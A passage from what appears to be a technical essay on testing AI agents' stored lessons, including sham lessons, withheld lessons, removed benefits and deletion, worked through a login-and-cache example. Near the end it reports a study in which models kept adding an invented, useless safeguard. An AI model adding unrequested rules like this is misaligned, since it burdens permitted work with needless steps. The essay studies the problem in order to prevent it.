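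The operator randomly assigns runs to receive the real lesson, the sham or no lesson. Comparing runs with the real lesson to runs with the sham measures the effect of the specific advice. Comparing runs with the sham to runs with no lesson measures the effect of having any lesson at all. The share of runs in which agents open the help page shows how readily they follow useless instructions.

A sham can also reveal the real cause. Suppose logins succeed 70% of the time with no lesson, 80% with the cache lesson and 80% with the sham. Both steps probably help because they take a few seconds, which gives the platform time to recover, so the lesson should be to wait.

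Several studies use parts of this test. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents lost their earlier context and had to continue from saved notes. Starting from the same state, agents succeeded 14.1 percentage points less often with blank notes than with their own notes, and 11.5 points less often with notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Most of the benefit therefore came from the task-specific information in the notes.

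The shams in other studies had no relevant content. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a passage about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat. Three models' solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower with the passage than without it, and all the differences were within the range of chance. But the passage did not match the real memories in length, so the comparison doesn't show what a longer irrelevant text would do. The passage also gave agents nothing to follow, so it couldn't show whether they would act on a useless step, as a sham containing one can.

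Testing many models on many measures produces false alarms. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audited the news outlets that six models cited. A memory about houseplants had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes overall, but one model cited right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often when given the memory. Six models and five outcomes make 30 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold one or two should look significant by chance. An operator can guard against false alarms by deciding beforehand which result matters and repeating any test that gives a surprising result.

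A sham test needs as many runs as a withholding test, plus runs for a third group. The operator also has to confirm that the sham step is useless, because a help page might tell the agent about the token.

The timing of a lesson may also matter. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes a test in which agents see the same helpful, misleading or unrelated text at the first decision, at every decision or only after several actions. Researchers then check whether the text changes an action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers from a harmful one. Applied to the sham lesson, this test would distinguish an agent that opens the help page once from one that keeps going back to it.

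### Removing a step's benefit

The fifth test, also a proposal, measures how long agents keep a step after it stops helping. On a test platform, clearing the cache raises login success from 70% to 95%. Once agents have learned this lesson, the operator removes the advantage without telling them, so logins succeed 70% of the time whether or not they clear the cache. The measure is the number of runs from then until agents stop clearing the cache or the memory writer changes the lesson.

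Suppose the earlier evidence favoured the lesson by 100 to 1. After the change, each login divides those odds by about 1.38 on average. An observer who counted every result would reach even odds after roughly 14 logins and 100 to 1 against the lesson after roughly 28. An observer who expected the platform to change occasionally would react sooner. An agent that still clears the cache after 200 runs has therefore kept the lesson much longer than the evidence justifies.

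Some persistence is reasonable if the step takes a second and does no harm. Agents may also drop a lesson too easily, as some models did after one chance failure in Nakayashiki's experiment. The test therefore needs a control platform where the step still helps but one login fails by chance. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) uses a similar design for stored facts. It establishes a fact, introduces a valid update or an unreliable contradiction, and then asks about the current and earlier states. Unrelated material in between prevents a system from passing by repeating whatever came last.

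The main difficulty is running enough separate series. All the runs in one series share a memory, so 200 runs give only one observation of when the lesson disappeared. Twenty copies of the memory with 50 runs each would be more informative than one copy with 1,000 runs.

Agents can also abandon a false belief by accident. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put coding agents on a simulated island with no assigned task and let them keep notes for 30 hours. One agent had recorded that a rock could not be placed on the ground, but it later tried from a greater height and succeeded. An agent following the cache lesson would need a similar reason to try a login without following it.

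### Trying a lesson outside its original conditions

Liang and colleagues and *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* already provide tests of misgeneralized procedures. The operator pairs tasks that look alike but need different actions, then measures how often agents use the lesson in each and how often using it does harm. In the login example, one platform could keep expired login data in its cache, another could keep none, and a third could store the agent's token there, so that clearing the cache would delete it.

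Pu and colleagues included such pairs in their trials. One request might include the boundary age of 18 and the next might exclude it, so a correction that fixed the first query would spoil the second. Agents using COUNTERMEM succeeded on 49.8% of these deceptively similar tasks, compared with 36.4% for ReasoningBank, the system of Ouyang and colleagues. The memory did harm in 11.8% of cases with COUNTERMEM and 27.6% with ReasoningBank. When Pu and colleagues removed the field stating when each correction applies, COUNTERMEM's rate of harm rose to 34.2%.

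Conditions are thus worth recording, but the operator should vary the wording of the test tasks as well as their content. In one set of arithmetic problems, Tran and colleagues gave a model examples that all used the phrase "per dozen". On a question that changed this wording, the model found the right answer, 10, and then multiplied it by 12.

A failure in the new setting alone doesn't show whether the lesson is superstitious or misgeneralized. Clearing the cache would have no effect on a platform without cached login data in either case, so the operator has to run the replay test on the original platform too. If clearing the cache helps only on the original platform, that suggests misgeneralization, and if it helps on neither, that suggests superstition.

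To run this test, someone has to think of the relevant conditions and build tasks around them. Agents would make the mistake less often in ordinary work than on deliberately difficult pairs.

### Deleting a lesson and waiting

Cloos and colleagues tested the effect of deleting an item from an agent's notes. After the 30 hours on the island, they set the agents measurable goals, such as building a tall tower. Removing the description of a technique made agents worse at the task that needed it, and removing a false belief improved their performance.

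A further test, which is a new proposal, checks whether a deleted lesson comes back. The operator makes several copies of the memory and deletes the lesson from each. The writer can see every stored run in some copies, but in the others the operator hides the runs in which agents followed the lesson. The system then carries on as usual, and the operator records how often and how soon an equivalent lesson returns. If it returns mainly in the copies where all the runs are visible, the old runs are probably reproducing it. *The Trap of Trajectory* describes this feedback.

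A lesson might also return because it is true, or because the underlying model may suggest clearing the cache whenever it reads about a failed login. A third set of copies, starting with a memory that never contained the lesson, would show how often the lesson appears anyway. The operator also has to recognise the lesson in different words, since "start with a fresh browser session" could bring back much the same habit.

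Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when a model wrote lessons about the same image questions several times. Later passes often duplicated existing lessons, so their system writes lessons only on the first pass and then only updates the scores. This limits repetition, but a system that keeps getting new tasks can't stop writing lessons altogether.

Twenty copies with ten writing sessions each require 200 sessions, plus the agent runs that supply them. The operator can save money by using stored runs, but then the test doesn't cover how the lesson shapes new runs.

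### A rule for fragments of failed runs

An untested rule for admitting lessons from failed runs could combine these checks:

1. The memory writer names the intermediate result and quotes the evidence that the agent reached it. If the result may have caused the later failure, the system rejects the fragment.
2. The system files the fragment under that result, with its conditions, a link to the original run and a count of every attempt, including failures.
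3. If the environment can return to an earlier state, the operator replays the fragment with and without each doubtful step. Only steps that clearly raise the success rate become part of the lesson.
4. If replay is impossible and the step is safe, the system marks the lesson as untested and withholds it from a random half of the runs that would receive it. The test ends when the results show a benefit or rule out one large enough to matter.
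5. A step that could do lasting damage needs a successful replay or a person's approval.
6. After admitting a lesson, the system still withholds it from one eligible run in ten. If the benefit disappears, the system deletes the lesson and hides the runs that used it from the memory writer.

For the failed deployment, the page after the login would be the evidence for the intermediate result, a successful login. Replays would show that clearing the cache before retrying works no better than just retrying. The memory would then store something like "If the password login fails, try again; about 70% of attempts work", with no mention of the cache.

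The rule would still admit some superstitions because, with a 5% two-sided threshold, about 2.5% of useless steps will seem beneficial by chance. The operator may find these later through the continued withholding in step 6.

Requiring evidence before a procedure enters memory matters because an agent may never remove a bad one. When Wang and colleagues let models repeatedly add safeguards and never remove any, the models added the invented safeguard even under neutral instructions, and it stayed. It did not change the game's results, so a score based only on stopping failures could not penalize it. An acceptance rule that required evidence of a real failure kept it out.

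| Test | Status | Superstitious procedure | Misgeneralized procedure | Plainly false lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted coincidence | New proposal | Shows how readily the writer creates one | Not tested | Not tested |
| Replay without a step | Established for successful runs, new for fragments of failed ones | Detects it, given enough replays | Detects it if replayed in both settings | Detects it if it adds a useless or harmful step |
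| Random withholding | Established method, less common for single lessons | Shows no benefit, given enough runs | Detects it if runs cover both settings | Detects it if it changes results |
| Sham lesson | New proposal | Separates the advice from the effect of having a lesson | Only if runs cover both settings | Only if the false advice changes results |
| Removed benefit | New proposal | Shows how long a useless habit lasts | Detects it when conditions change over time | Not tested |
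| New conditions | Established | Needs a replay in the original setting as well | Detects it | Detects it if it causes errors |
| Deletion and waiting | Deletion established, waiting new | Shows whether it returns | Shows whether it returns | Shows whether it returns |
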